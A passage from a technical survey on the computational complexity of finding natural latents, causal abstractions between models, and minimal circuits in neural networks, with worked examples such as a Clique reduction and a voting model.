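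The component's name is the only variable we have to test. A redundant variable must have the same value at both ends of every line, so it can't change within a component. The component's name is therefore the most detailed redundant variable. A natural latent can't be less detailed, because by the argument about Alice and Bob it determines every redundant variable, including the component's name. Testing the name takes time roughly proportional to the number of cells in the table.

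Finding the components can be much harder if we have only a program that generates the pairs. For example, suppose a program picks a random state of a computer's memory as X₁ and sets X₂ to either the same state or the state one step later. Two states are in the same component exactly when the computations that start from them eventually reach a common state. Deciding whether they do is PSPACE-complete, so even checking whether two values of X₁ are in the same component can be extremely slow.

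### What happens without redundancy

Suppose we require only mediation and look for a hidden variable with as few values as possible. For a given value λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so their joint probabilities form a table in which each entry is a row factor times a column factor. The full table is a weighted sum of these product tables:

P(x₁, x₂) = Σ P(λ) P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ), summed over the values of λ.

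A mediator with at most k values therefore exists exactly when we can write the table as a sum of at most k product tables with no negative entries. The smallest such k is the table's nonnegative rank. If we allowed negative entries, it would be the ordinary rank from linear algebra, which we can compute in polynomial time.

The two ranks can differ even in a small table. Here, eight of the sixteen pairs each have probability 1/8.

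| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The ordinary rank is 3, because rows 1 and 4 have the same sum as rows 2 and 3. But the positive entries of a product table form a rectangle, meaning all the cells where some set of rows meets some set of columns, and this rectangle must avoid the zeros in the full table. No two rows have positive entries in more than one common column, so a rectangle can cover at most two of the eight positive cells. Covering all eight takes at least four rectangles, so the hidden variable needs at least four values.

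Only the row or the column can serve as a hidden variable with just four values. If Alice uses the row and Bob uses the column, neither can work out the other's variable from their own, since row 1, for example, goes with both column a and column b. There is no natural latent either, because the lines between rows and columns form a single loop, so everything belongs to one connected component.

The row and column have one bit of mutual information, which means that learning the row reduces our uncertainty about the column by one bit on average. No redundant variable carries any information about this pair, but every mediator carries at least two bits. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects these quantities to two older definitions of common information, Péter Gács and János Körner's for redundant variables and Aaron Wyner's for mediators. An exact natural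 latent exists only when the two definitions give the same value.

In larger tables, rectangles can overlap, and we also have to decide how to divide each cell's probability among them. Stephen Vavasis proved in *On the Complexity of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a table's nonnegative rank equals its ordinary rank. For any fixed k, however, Arora, Ge, Kannan and Moitra showed in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2012) how to decide in polynomial time whether k values are enough. The exponent in the running time grows with k, so the method quickly becomes impractical. They also showed that if the exponent could grow much more slowly than k, SAT would have a far faster algorithm than most theorists think possible.

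Redundancy removes these choices because each row and each column must determine the hidden variable, and so can belong to only one rectangle. The rectangles therefore can't overlap, and the lines in the drawing determine which rows and columns go together. When a natural latent exists, it is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it and so must have at least as many values. Finding the smallest mediator is therefore easy for tables with an exact natural latent, though it is hard in general.

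### One part in a million

The special case is also fragile. If we move one millionth of the total probability in the first table from row 2, column a, to row 2, column c, row 2 gains a line to c, which joins the two components into one. Row 1 still never occurs with c, so X₁ and X₂ are not independent in the table as a whole, and there is no longer an exact natural latent. But for practical purposes, nothing has changed. The row and the column still indicate the same block all but one time in a million, and knowing the column leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the row's block.

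*Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, notes that if every combination of values has nonzero probability, an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are already independent. In the drawing, such a system has a line from every row to every column. Any model that allows for measurement errors is likely to give every combination some probability. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) also notes that one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact latent. We could not settle whether an exact latent exists by collecting data, because a pair of values we have never observed may just be rare.

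Ignoring any line with a very small probability fixes the altered table, where the smallest original entry is 60,000 times as large as the new one, but it doesn't work for Carol's coin. A batch with 500 heads often goes with one that has 510, a batch with 510 often goes with one that has 520, and so on, so chains of fairly common pairs connect almost every count to every other. We would have to cut the range of counts into intervals ourselves. With one cut in the middle, the hidden variable is the majority side, which both batches usually reveal. But the majority side accounts for less than one of the nearly four bits of mutual information between the batches. More cuts would explain more of the correlation, but the two batches would also land in different intervals more often.

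Small probabilities also make translation difficult. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that receives a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost sure that the channel copies its input, while Bob is almost sure that it is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, since that much evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. Yet Alice has an approximate natural latent of a million bits, and Bob has one that contains no information. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

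The measure itself may be at fault, since Alice and Bob clearly expect very different things and a single look at the channel would greatly surprise one of them. The post considers this possibility and also offers a partial repair that uses a different pair of latents. These still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits, on average, about what each value implies for the data.

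### Removing the noise

We can relax redundancy by letting the hidden variable include some randomness. The weaker condition is that once we know X₁, learning X₂ tells us nothing more about Λ, and the same holds with X₁ and X₂ exchanged. For example, suppose Λ is the block in the first table together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. Neither the row nor the column reveals the toss, but once we know one of them, the other tells us nothing more about Λ, so the weaker condition holds exactly. Here we can just delete the toss, but when the conditions hold only approximately, it is much harder to tell which part of the variable is noise.

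In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a *$500 Bounty* for a proof that we can always remove the noise without making the errors much worse. That August they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in it that nobody could repair.

Harwood pointed out that two noise-free variables are always available, which gives some bounds without a full proof. A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is the uncertainty about X₁ that remains once we know X₂. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its only error is the mutual information of X₁ and X₂. In the families of tables that Harwood and Gillen tested numerically, the best noise-free variable never had more than about twice the total error of the best noisy one.

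Lorell (2026) settled the question in *Redux* with a proof written with help from AI models and checked in Lean. For any finite table, some noise-free function of X₁ and X₂ has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any noisy variable, where total error is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. Readers soon lowered the constant to 698 and then 96, and one showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. Another reader had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, and the new proof covers that version too, so Lorell is unlikely to have proved the wrong statement.

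The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. A stronger version would have capped the mediation error at its old value and bounded only the redundancy errors, but a reader posted a counterexample by the AI model Claude Opus 5. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Suppose the noisy variable reveals X₁ one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits, and its mediation error is slightly lower than a constant's. The cap therefore rules out a constant, and every other noise-free variable has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. The ratio would be larger if the noisy variable revealed X₁ less often.

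The theorem lets anyone computing an approximate natural latent search a finite list of ways to group the table's cells instead of an infinite range of noisy variables. A computer can score any one grouping quickly, so deciding whether some grouping has a total error below a given limit is essentially an NP problem. But a 4×4 table already allows about ten billion groupings, and a 10×10 table allows more than 10¹¹⁵. Lorell's proof shows that a good grouping exists but doesn't give a way to construct it.

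There seems to be no published result on whether finding the best grouping, or a nearly best one, is NP-hard. Even-Dar and Mansour's work gives a reason to suspect that it is, because merging similar states becomes NP-hard when a small tolerance is allowed. But redundancy makes the exact problem easy by leaving nothing to choose, and it may still help somewhat when the noise is small.

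## How hard is it to check, and to find, a map between two causal models?

The hidden variables discussed so far summarise a probability distribution. A causal model also predicts what happens after an intervention, so a map between two causal models has to translate interventions as well as states. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines when such a translation is correct, and much of the later work builds on its definitions.

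### Merging voters into groups

In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposition, and the campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, one for each person's vote, and one for the total number of votes in favour. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the advertisements affect all members of a group in the same way. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with three group totals, and the overall total with a variable for which side won. This reduces about 6 × 10²⁹ patterns of votes to 39,304 combinations of group totals.

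Each model also depends on a context, meaning the values that its equations take as given. Here the context fixes how each person would vote under each combination of advertisements, and which advertisements the campaign runs if nobody intervenes. Let M(u, i) be the state that model M reaches in context u after intervention i. A high-level model M_H is an abstraction of a low-level model M_L under the map τ if

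τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i, where τ_U translates contexts and ω translates interventions. On the left we intervene and then summarise, and on the right we summarise and then intervene. Beckers and Halpern also require τ and τ_U to reach every high-level state and context, so that nothing in the high-level model lacks a low-level counterpart.

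τ determines ω. A low-level intervention leaves some low-level states possible, and τ maps these to a set of high-level states. ω translates the intervention to the high-level intervention that leaves exactly that set possible, if there is one. For example, making 20 particular members of the first group vote yes and the other 13 vote no translates to setting the group's total to 20. Making the third voter vote yes and leaving the other votes alone has no translation. It rules out a total of 0 but leaves every total from 1 to 33 possible, and no setting of the group's total does that. Interventions without a translation can't be among the allowed ones.

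Earlier definitions let researchers choose ω separately, which is too permissive. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ in one model, but the two variables are unrelated in another. Suppose also that the only allowed interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. We can then pair the interventions so that their results always match, which makes each model count as an abstraction of the other.

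In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable depends on its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none. Every high-level intervention must also have a low-level counterpart. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses the voting model, which meets these conditions, as an example. Some useful abstractions do not meet them. For example, we can summarise an object's mass m, speed v and height h by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh, but both energies depend on the mass. This summary works only if we forbid setting the mass alone. Setting only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so ω maps it to no intervention, even though the object's energies change.

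Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, an abstraction must be constructive if every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart and every low-level intervention that can be translated is allowed. If so, a search could ignore all maps with overlapping groups of low-level variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of abstractions that meet these conditions but are not constructive. However, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024) proved in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* that the conjecture holds when both models and the map are linear.

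### What a check has to compare

If we allow every intervention in the voting model that has a translation, the high-level model has 1,157,625 interventions and the low-level model has about 6 × 10³². There are 573 million ways to give the first group a total of 20, and all of them must lead to the same high-level result. If each voter can respond to the four combinations of advertisements in any of 16 ways, there are also more than 10¹¹⁹ contexts. We don't need to run all of these, because the low-level model only adds up the votes and its equations show that the group totals are enough, but other models may not have such a shortcut.

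Given a complete list of contexts and interventions, we can check a map in time polynomial in the length of the list. For each low-level context, we record the translated results of all the allowed interventions and look for a high-level context with the same record. We also check that each record has at least as many low-level contexts as high-level ones.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose running time is measured in the same way. The paper studies maps that are only roughly right, and defines the error as the largest gap between the two sides of the equation over all contexts and allowed interventions. It then asks whether the error can be attributed to the low-level model, meaning that we could change that model's equations so that the high-level model abstracts it exactly. If the map is constructive, such a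 repaired model always exists, and the algorithm finds one in time polynomial in the number of allowed interventions multiplied by the number of contexts. For the voters, that product is enormous, even though the model's equations fit on a page.

For maps that are not constructive, they show only that the question is in NP, measured against the same product. Sometimes no repair exists. In one of their examples, the high-level variables record whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C, and in the high-level model both pairs are always equal. In a model that matched it, setting A would have to change B and setting B would have to change A, which is impossible without loops.

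The largest gap may also be the wrong measure, because it may come from an unlikely low-level intervention. For example, one way to set a room to 70°F is to superheat one corner and freeze the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an error that weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be the one that happens. For any one high-level intervention, we can estimate this average error from random runs, but those runs can easily miss the worst case.

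Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, test a map by setting one group of high-level variables, observing another group, and comparing the probabilities that the two models give. They take the map's error to be the largest difference over all pairs of non-overlapping groups. With n high-level variables there are 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 such pairs to test, which is 57,002 for ten variables and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Testing each variable only against its direct causes takes just n tests, but it can miss errors, because the error of a chain of causes can't be calculated from the errors of its links.

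A longer list of interventions is not always better, though. In one simulation, the aim was to predict lung cancer after a change in the environment. For one setting, the high-level model gave a 44.5 percent chance of cancer. Predicting through the low-level model gave 56.3 percent with the map that did best on the short list, and 19.4 percent with the map that did best on a longer one. The second map was a compromise among many interventions that did not matter for this prediction.

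These counts also leave out how much computation a single test takes. Zennaro and colleagues represent each map as a matrix with a column for every combination of low-level values. For one group of 33 voters, the matrix has 8.6 billion columns.

### When the models come as programs

An elementary argument, like the earlier one that embedded a formula in the two-pairs network, shows that no choice of tests avoids this difficulty in general. Take any logical formula with n variables. In the low-level model, the context sets each variable to true or false, and a Boolean circuit computes a single variable X, which is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if false. The high-level model has one context and one variable, Y, which is 0 unless someone sets it to 1. The map is Y = X.

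Setting X has the same effect as setting Y, so the two models can disagree only when neither variable is set. Without an intervention, they agree in every context exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, so checking the map is coNP-hard. All of the difficulty comes from the 2ⁿ contexts, because the map is constructive, each model has a single variable, and there are only three cases to consider (set X to 0, set it to 1, or leave it alone).

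If τ, τ_U and ω also come as fast programs, one context and one intervention are enough to prove a failure, so testing the equation is coNP-complete. (Confirming that the maps reach every high-level state and context is a separate problem.)

To find a map, we can ask whether any map with a description of at most k bits passes in every context and under every allowed intervention. This question has the form "is there a choice that works for every case?", so it belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It is at least coNP-hard, even when the only candidates are Y = X and Y = not X. To show this, we add a variable to the formula above and require it to be true as well. The new formula is then false in at least one case, so Y = not X always fails, and Y = X works exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

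These arguments do not show that the search is as hard as every problem at the second level, and there appears to be no published completeness result for causal abstraction. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) has the closest result. Under a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, deciding whether one event was an actual cause of another is complete for the second level when the proposed cause is a single event. Simas's problem of choosing which inputs to keep is complete for the same level when some combinations can't occur, so a similar result for causal abstraction would not be surprising.

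### Counting the candidates

*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) treats the search for an abstraction as a combinatorial optimisation problem. The unknowns can include the number of high-level variables, the values they take, the rules that connect them, and the map between the two models. It leaves the problem's complexity to future work and solves a small example, with variables for stress, smoking and lung cancer, by trying every possibility.

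Even the number of ways to group the variables quickly becomes unmanageable. With twelve low-level variables and two high-level ones, each low-level variable can go to the first, to the second or to neither, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 assignments. Excluding those that leave a high-level variable empty gives 3¹² − 2 × 2¹² + 1 = 523,250. A computer can try them all, since each one needs only two tests when there are two high-level variables. But sorting 99 voters into three groups, with some left out, allows about 4 × 10⁵⁹ assignments.

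We also have to decide how each group determines its high-level variable. A group of six binary variables has 64 combinations of values, and a binary high-level variable can be 0 or 1 for each, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible rules for the group. In the twelve-variable example, choosing the groups is therefore the small part of the search. Most methods save time mainly by restricting the rules, for example to weighted sums.

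If the high-level model is also unknown, the search has a useless solution, which is a model with a single variable that has a single value. Its error is zero because it is never wrong. Zennaro and colleagues therefore add a penalty for lost information. In a simulation from their 2023 paper, part of a large model passes through a smaller one and back. In the large model, smokers had a 76.6 percent chance of a car accident. This fell to 34.1 percent when the map was chosen only for consistency between the two levels, and to 68.0 percent when it was chosen to lose the least information.

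### Replacing enumeration

One alternative is to turn each all-or-nothing choice into a fraction, so that gradient descent can adjust all the choices together. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023), Zennaro and other colleagues do this for all the tests at once. The same part of a map appears in several tests, and fitting each test separately could give incompatible answers. The method needs both models and the grouping of the variables, so it searches only for the rules. It also has no guarantee of finding the best ones. (Geiger and colleagues' search for rotations in a neural network also uses gradient descent.)

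Felekis and colleagues (2024) use optimal transport, which looks for the way to turn one distribution into another that minimizes a total penalty for moving probability. Here the distributions come from the low-level and high-level models, before and after interventions. A basic transport problem takes time polynomial in the number of states, but thirty binary variables have about a billion states. The method also needs data from both levels and, as Massidda and colleagues note, the graph showing which high-level variables affect which others.

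The saving is much larger in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Suppose Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃ + X₄, and in the high-level model Y₂ rises by one when Y₁ does. If X₃ and X₄ do not affect each other, the low-level model fits if and only if X₁'s effects on X₃ and X₄ add up to 1, and X₂'s do too. For example, X₁ could act only on X₃, with weight 1, while X₂ acts on both, with weights 0.3 and 0.7. If X₂'s weights added up to 2 instead, raising Y₁ by one would raise Y₂ by one if we changed X₁, but by two if we changed X₂.

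Massidda and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient. For each pair of groups i and j, with i earlier in the causal order, it requires

W_ij s_j = m_ij t_i.

Here W_ij holds the weights from the variables in group i to those in group j, t_i holds the weights that combine the variables in group i into the high-level variable Y_i, and m_ij is the weight from Y_i to Y_j. The vector s_j gives the total effect on Y_j of disturbing each variable in group j, including effects that pass through other variables in the group. For example, if X₃ also fed X₄ with weight 1, disturbing X₃ would count twice. Checking the condition takes roughly as many steps as there are possible weights, about a million for a thousand variables, and covers infinitely many interventions.

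The graph alone can rule out some groupings. Suppose X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and we want to merge X₁ and X₂ into Y₁ and use X₃ as Y₂. If we hold X₂ fixed and change X₁, Y₁ changes but Y₂ does not. If we hold X₁ fixed and change X₂, both change, so no choice of weights can make this grouping work.

Finding the map is also easy in this setting if we have some paired observations, meaning measurements of both levels at once. We fit each high-level variable as a weighted sum of all the low-level ones, and those with nonzero weights form its group. This takes one regression per high-level variable, instead of checking the 523,250 assignments. In simulations by Massidda and colleagues, the number of paired observations had to approach the number of low-level variables, so a dozen or so might be enough here. Their method then uses the map to recover the causal graphs at both levels. It assumes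 that the noise is not Gaussian, there are no hidden common causes, and no effects cancel out. We must also already be able to measure the high-level variables, which is often the hard part.

*Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) studies networks of causal models at different levels of detail. The authors assume that the models are Gaussian and the maps between them are linear and constructive. Finding the maps then splits into a separate problem for each link in the network, and their formulation avoids nonconvex objectives, where a search can get stuck on an answer that is better only than nearby ones. They tested the method on synthetic data.

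### Finding high-level variables that nobody has specified

Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026), in *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, note that the earlier methods they survey need every high-level variable to be specified in advance, either by definition or through data. Their algorithm starts with only some of these variables, such as a treatment and an outcome. Low-level variables outside the groups that represent the treatment and the outcome may influence both, which would distort any estimate of the treatment's effect. The algorithm identifies which low-level variables must belong to new high-level variables, then tries the ways of grouping them.

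There are 4,213,597 ways to group twelve variables. The algorithm can often skip most of them, because two variables can share a group only if they feed the same set of existing high-level variables through their direct effects. If this rule splits the twelve into two sets of six, only 41,209 groupings remain.

Data can reduce the work further. A low-level variable influences the treatment and the outcome only through its own high-level variable, so the members of a group must affect them in the same proportions. If one variable adds 2 to the treatment and 4 to the outcome, another that adds 1 and 2 could belong with it, but one that adds 1 and 3 could not. We can estimate these effects by regression and then group the variables whose effects are proportional. At most one solution gives every group its own proportions, and the method finds it if the regression is exact. The method still needs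 linear models, the weights that define the starting variables, and the low-level causal graph. *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) shows how to recover that graph in polynomial time if each variable has only a few neighbours.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, start with no high-level variables. They assume that every effect of one low-level variable on another passes through one of a small number of hidden factors, which become the high-level variables. In a table with a one wherever the row's variable affects the column's, each factor appears as a rectangle of ones, because every variable that affects the factor also affects every variable the factor affects. The rectangles can overlap, as they could in the search for hidden variables, and finding the fewest rectangles that cover all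 the ones is NP-hard.

The remedy is to assume that each factor has two anchors, one low-level variable that feeds only that factor and another that receives input only from it. The first variable's row in the table then shows exactly what the factor feeds, and the second variable's column shows exactly what feeds the factor. We can find these rows and columns by pairwise comparison, because no other nonzero row or column fits strictly inside them. The hard covering problem then becomes easy, and its solution is unique apart from the order of the factors. Assuming anchors is weaker than assuming a constructive abstraction, since most low-level variables can still belong to several factors.

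In practice the table is unknown, so Saulus and colleagues fit it by gradient descent to data from before and after interventions, with a penalty for factors that lack anchors. They tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors. When the rules into or out of the factors were linear, the correlation between the learned and true factors averaged 0.83. A perfect score is 1, but randomly mixing the true factors still gave 0.64 to 0.70 in a subset of these tests, so 0.83 is a smaller success than it appears. When both sets of rules were nonlinear, the average fell to 0.63, although a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79. All the simulated systems were built to have anchors, so the tests don't measure how well the method would work without them.

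## How hard is it to find the smallest circuit behind a network's behaviour?

A neural network may have millions of neurons, so before we try to match groups of them to high-level variables, it helps to know which ones a behaviour depends on. Researchers hope that a small circuit accounts for most of a network's behaviour on any one task, and Adolfi and colleagues studied how much computation it takes to find such a circuit. They worked with multi-layer perceptrons, whose neurons sit in successive layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and typically passes on the result only if it is positive. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons.

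In this setting a circuit is a set of neurons, and running it alone means deleting all the others, so that they output zero. The full network always reproduces its own behaviour, so most of the questions worth asking limit the circuit to at most k neurons. The table lists the main ones, which concern one given input or a finite list of inputs unless otherwise noted.

| Query | What it asks | Complexity |
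|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Do some k or fewer neurons give the network's output on their own? | NP-complete |
| Sufficient circuit, every input | Do some k or fewer neurons give the network's output on every possible input? | Complete for the second level (Σp2) |
| Counting | How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete for given inputs, #P-hard for every input |
| Ablated circuit | Does deleting some k or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
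| Clamped circuit | Does fixing some k or fewer neurons at a chosen value change the output? | NP-complete |
| Patched circuit | Can k or fewer neurons, set to their values from a second input, make the network give its output for that second input? | NP-complete |
| Necessary circuit | Do some k or fewer neurons overlap every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the deletion of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete |
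| Concept neurons | Which neurons are active on every example of a concept and on none of the counterexamples? | Polynomial |

Researchers ask these questions for different purposes. A small sufficient circuit is a short description of how the network produces an output. A necessary circuit is more useful for control, because deleting it disables every sufficient circuit, including any backups. Deletion is often criticised for setting a neuron to zero, a value it may never take in normal use. Patching addresses this by giving the neuron a value it takes on some real input.

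Finding concept neurons is easy because we can examine each neuron separately. Given a thousand photographs, half of dogs, we run the network on each one and keep any neuron whose activity exceeds a threshold on every dog photograph and on no others. This shows that the neuron carries information about dogs, but not that the network uses that information. The other questions are about sets of neurons, and a network with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰⁰ such sets.

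The ablation problem is to decide whether some deletion of up to k neurons changes the output, and the robustness problem is to decide whether no such deletion does. Ablation is NP-complete, so robustness, its complement, is coNP-complete. But if only 20 neurons are candidates for deletion, we can try all of the million or so ways to delete some of them.

Counting the small sufficient circuits would help us judge whether a random search might work, since we could expect to find one that way if there were many. But if a behaviour depends on ten particular neurons out of 1,000, a random set of twenty contains all ten about once in 10¹⁸ tries. Méloux and colleagues could count the circuits in their network only because it was tiny.

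### Hiding a graph problem in a network

The proof that finding a small sufficient circuit is NP-hard starts from Clique. The problem is to decide, given a list of people and their friendships, whether some k of them are all friends with each other. Clique is NP-complete, and Adolfi and colleagues show in their appendix how to turn any instance of it into a network.

Suppose there are five people, A to E, and six friendships: AB, BC, AC, CD, DE and AE. We want to know whether any three of the people are mutual friends. The network has four layers:

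1. a single input neuron, which we set to 1
2. a neuron for each person, which is active if the input neuron is
3. a neuron for each friendship, which is active only if the neurons for both friends are
4. an output neuron, which gives 1 if at least three friendship neurons are active and 0 otherwise.

The full network has thirteen neurons. All six friendship neurons are active, so it outputs 1. A circuit that also outputs 1 needs the input neuron, the output neuron, at least three friendship neurons, and the neuron of every person in those friendships. Choosing AB, BC and AC involves three people and gives a circuit of eight neurons, while choosing CD, DE and AE involves four people and gives a circuit of nine. Three friendships can involve as few as three people only if those people are all friends with each other. So a sufficient circuit of eight neurons exists exactly when the graph contains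 three mutual friends.

The same argument works for any k. Among k mutual friends there are k(k − 1)/2 friendships, so we set the output neuron's threshold to that number and ask for a circuit of at most

2 + k + k(k − 1)/2

neurons. (If the whole graph has fewer friendships than that, there is no clique to look for.) It takes very little time to write down the network, so finding the smallest sufficient circuit is at least as hard as Clique.

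For a given list of inputs, the question is also in NP, so we can translate it into a SAT problem of reasonable size and use a SAT solver on it. SAT solvers aren't guaranteed to finish quickly, but after decades of development they often solve large practical problems. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers understand these solvers much better than they understand the heuristics used to find circuits.

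That translation doesn't work if the circuit must match the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like Simas's problem of choosing which inputs to keep. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect, any translation into a single SAT problem will sometimes be impractically long.

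### Why shallow networks do not help

The problem is hard even for networks with only a few layers. The network in the proof has four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, and all its weights are 0 or 1.

Looking only for small circuits does not remove the difficulty either. Clique is a standard W[1]-hard problem, so theorists expect it to have no fixed-parameter algorithm for small numbers of mutual friends. In the construction above, the size of the circuit and the largest bias depend only on the number of mutual friends. A fixed-parameter algorithm for small circuits would therefore give us one for small cliques. This remains true if we also fix the depth, the weights and the numbers of inputs and outputs at their small values.

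The width of the layers is missing from this list because the second layer has a neuron for every person, so it grows with the graph. If depth and width both stay small, the whole network is small and we can try every set of neurons, but the networks that people want to understand are too large for this. Grouping neurons into larger units also shortens the search. With 20 units there are only about a million sets to try, but we learn less about what happens inside each unit.

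A LessWrong commenter on the paper by Adolfi and colleagues suspected that it defines its problems so broadly that they are bound to include something very hard. The construction partly answers this objection, because its network is about as simple as it could be in depth, weights, inputs and outputs. The objection is stronger if it is about how networks are produced, because this one was constructed rather than trained.

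### Accepting a rough answer

Adolfi and colleagues also consider several approaches that allow a nearly optimal or occasionally wrong answer about sufficient circuits. They rule out all of these approaches, though some of the results are narrower than they seem.

The first is an additive guarantee, such as a circuit at most five neurons larger than the smallest. A small change to the network of friends shows that this is no easier. We replace each person's neuron with six copies and make a friendship neuron active only if all twelve copies of the two friends' neurons are active. If there are three mutual friends, the smallest circuit now has 2 + 18 + 3 = 23 neurons. Otherwise, the circuit must include at least four people, so it has at least 2 + 24 + 3 = 29. A method that always came within five neurons of the minimum would return a circuit with at most 28 neurons in the first case and at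 least 29 in the second, so it would solve Clique. For a larger tolerance, we add more copies.

They also show that there is no polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is a method that gets within any percentage of the minimum we choose, taking longer as the percentage shrinks. So for some percentage, no polynomial-time method can always get that close to the minimum. This doesn't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size.

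The last group of exclusions covers methods that may occasionally fail. Two of these methods use random choices. One always runs fast but has a small chance of being wrong, and the other is always right but has a small chance of running slowly. Neither can exist for these problems if, as most theorists believe, randomness does not make NP-hard problems easy.

A third kind of method runs fast and gives the wrong answer on only a few inputs. The number of errors may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. A method that failed on one network in a billion would exceed this limit, so the theorem does not rule out such a method, which most engineers would find useful.

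### Explaining a prediction by its inputs

Before anyone had worked out the complexity of finding circuits in artificial networks, researchers studied how hard it is to explain a single prediction by pointing to features of the input. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses software to reject papers. One explanation for a rejection might be that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the software rejects every such paper. A set of features that guarantees the outcome, whatever the other features are, is called a sufficient reason.

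They compared how hard it is to answer three such questions for three kinds of model. A perceptron is a single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a slightly more general form of decision tree.

| Question about one prediction | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that flips the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
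| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Complete for Σp2 |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The perceptron's sufficient reasons are easy to find because each feature contributes separately to the sum. We fix features one at a time, starting with those that could do the most to change the outcome, until the rest could not flip it even if they all changed. No such ranking exists in general for a network with hidden layers, because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

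For the same kind of network, the smallest sufficient reason for one prediction is harder to find than the smallest sufficient circuit for one input, although both problems are called local. A sufficient reason must hold for every way of filling in the remaining features, so even checking one is coNP-complete. A circuit for one input has to work only on that input, so checking it takes a single run.

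Barceló and colleagues also proved that some questions about predictions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones, which gives some support to the common belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret. This is compatible with the result about circuits, because W[1] is the lowest in a series of increasingly hard classes, and a problem that is already W[1]-hard with four layers could still get harder with more.

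### Ten tests for a weaker answer

Adolfi and colleagues also looked for a weaker question that is easy to answer and still worth asking. In a minimal circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, a neuron without which the circuit stops working. They call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and we know at least one breaking point. The rest of the circuit may contain any number of neurons that do nothing useful.

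To find a quasi-minimal circuit in a network of 1,024 neurons, we put the neurons in some order and search for how many to keep, counting from the first. Keeping all 1,024 works, because that is the full network, and keeping none fails, unless an empty network happens to give the right output. We first test the first 512. If they work, we test the first 256 next, and if they fail, we test the first 768. Each test halves the range that contains a change from failing to working, so after ten tests we have two neighbouring numbers, such as 300, which fails, and 301, which works. The first 301 neurons are then a quasi-minimal circuit, and neuron 301 is a breaking point.

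If we add neurons in order and the output starts wrong and ends right, then at some point adding a single neuron must change it from wrong to right. Binary search always finds such a point, and needs only twenty tests for a million neurons. This works even if the output switches between right and wrong many times along the way, so the method does not assume that larger circuits work better.

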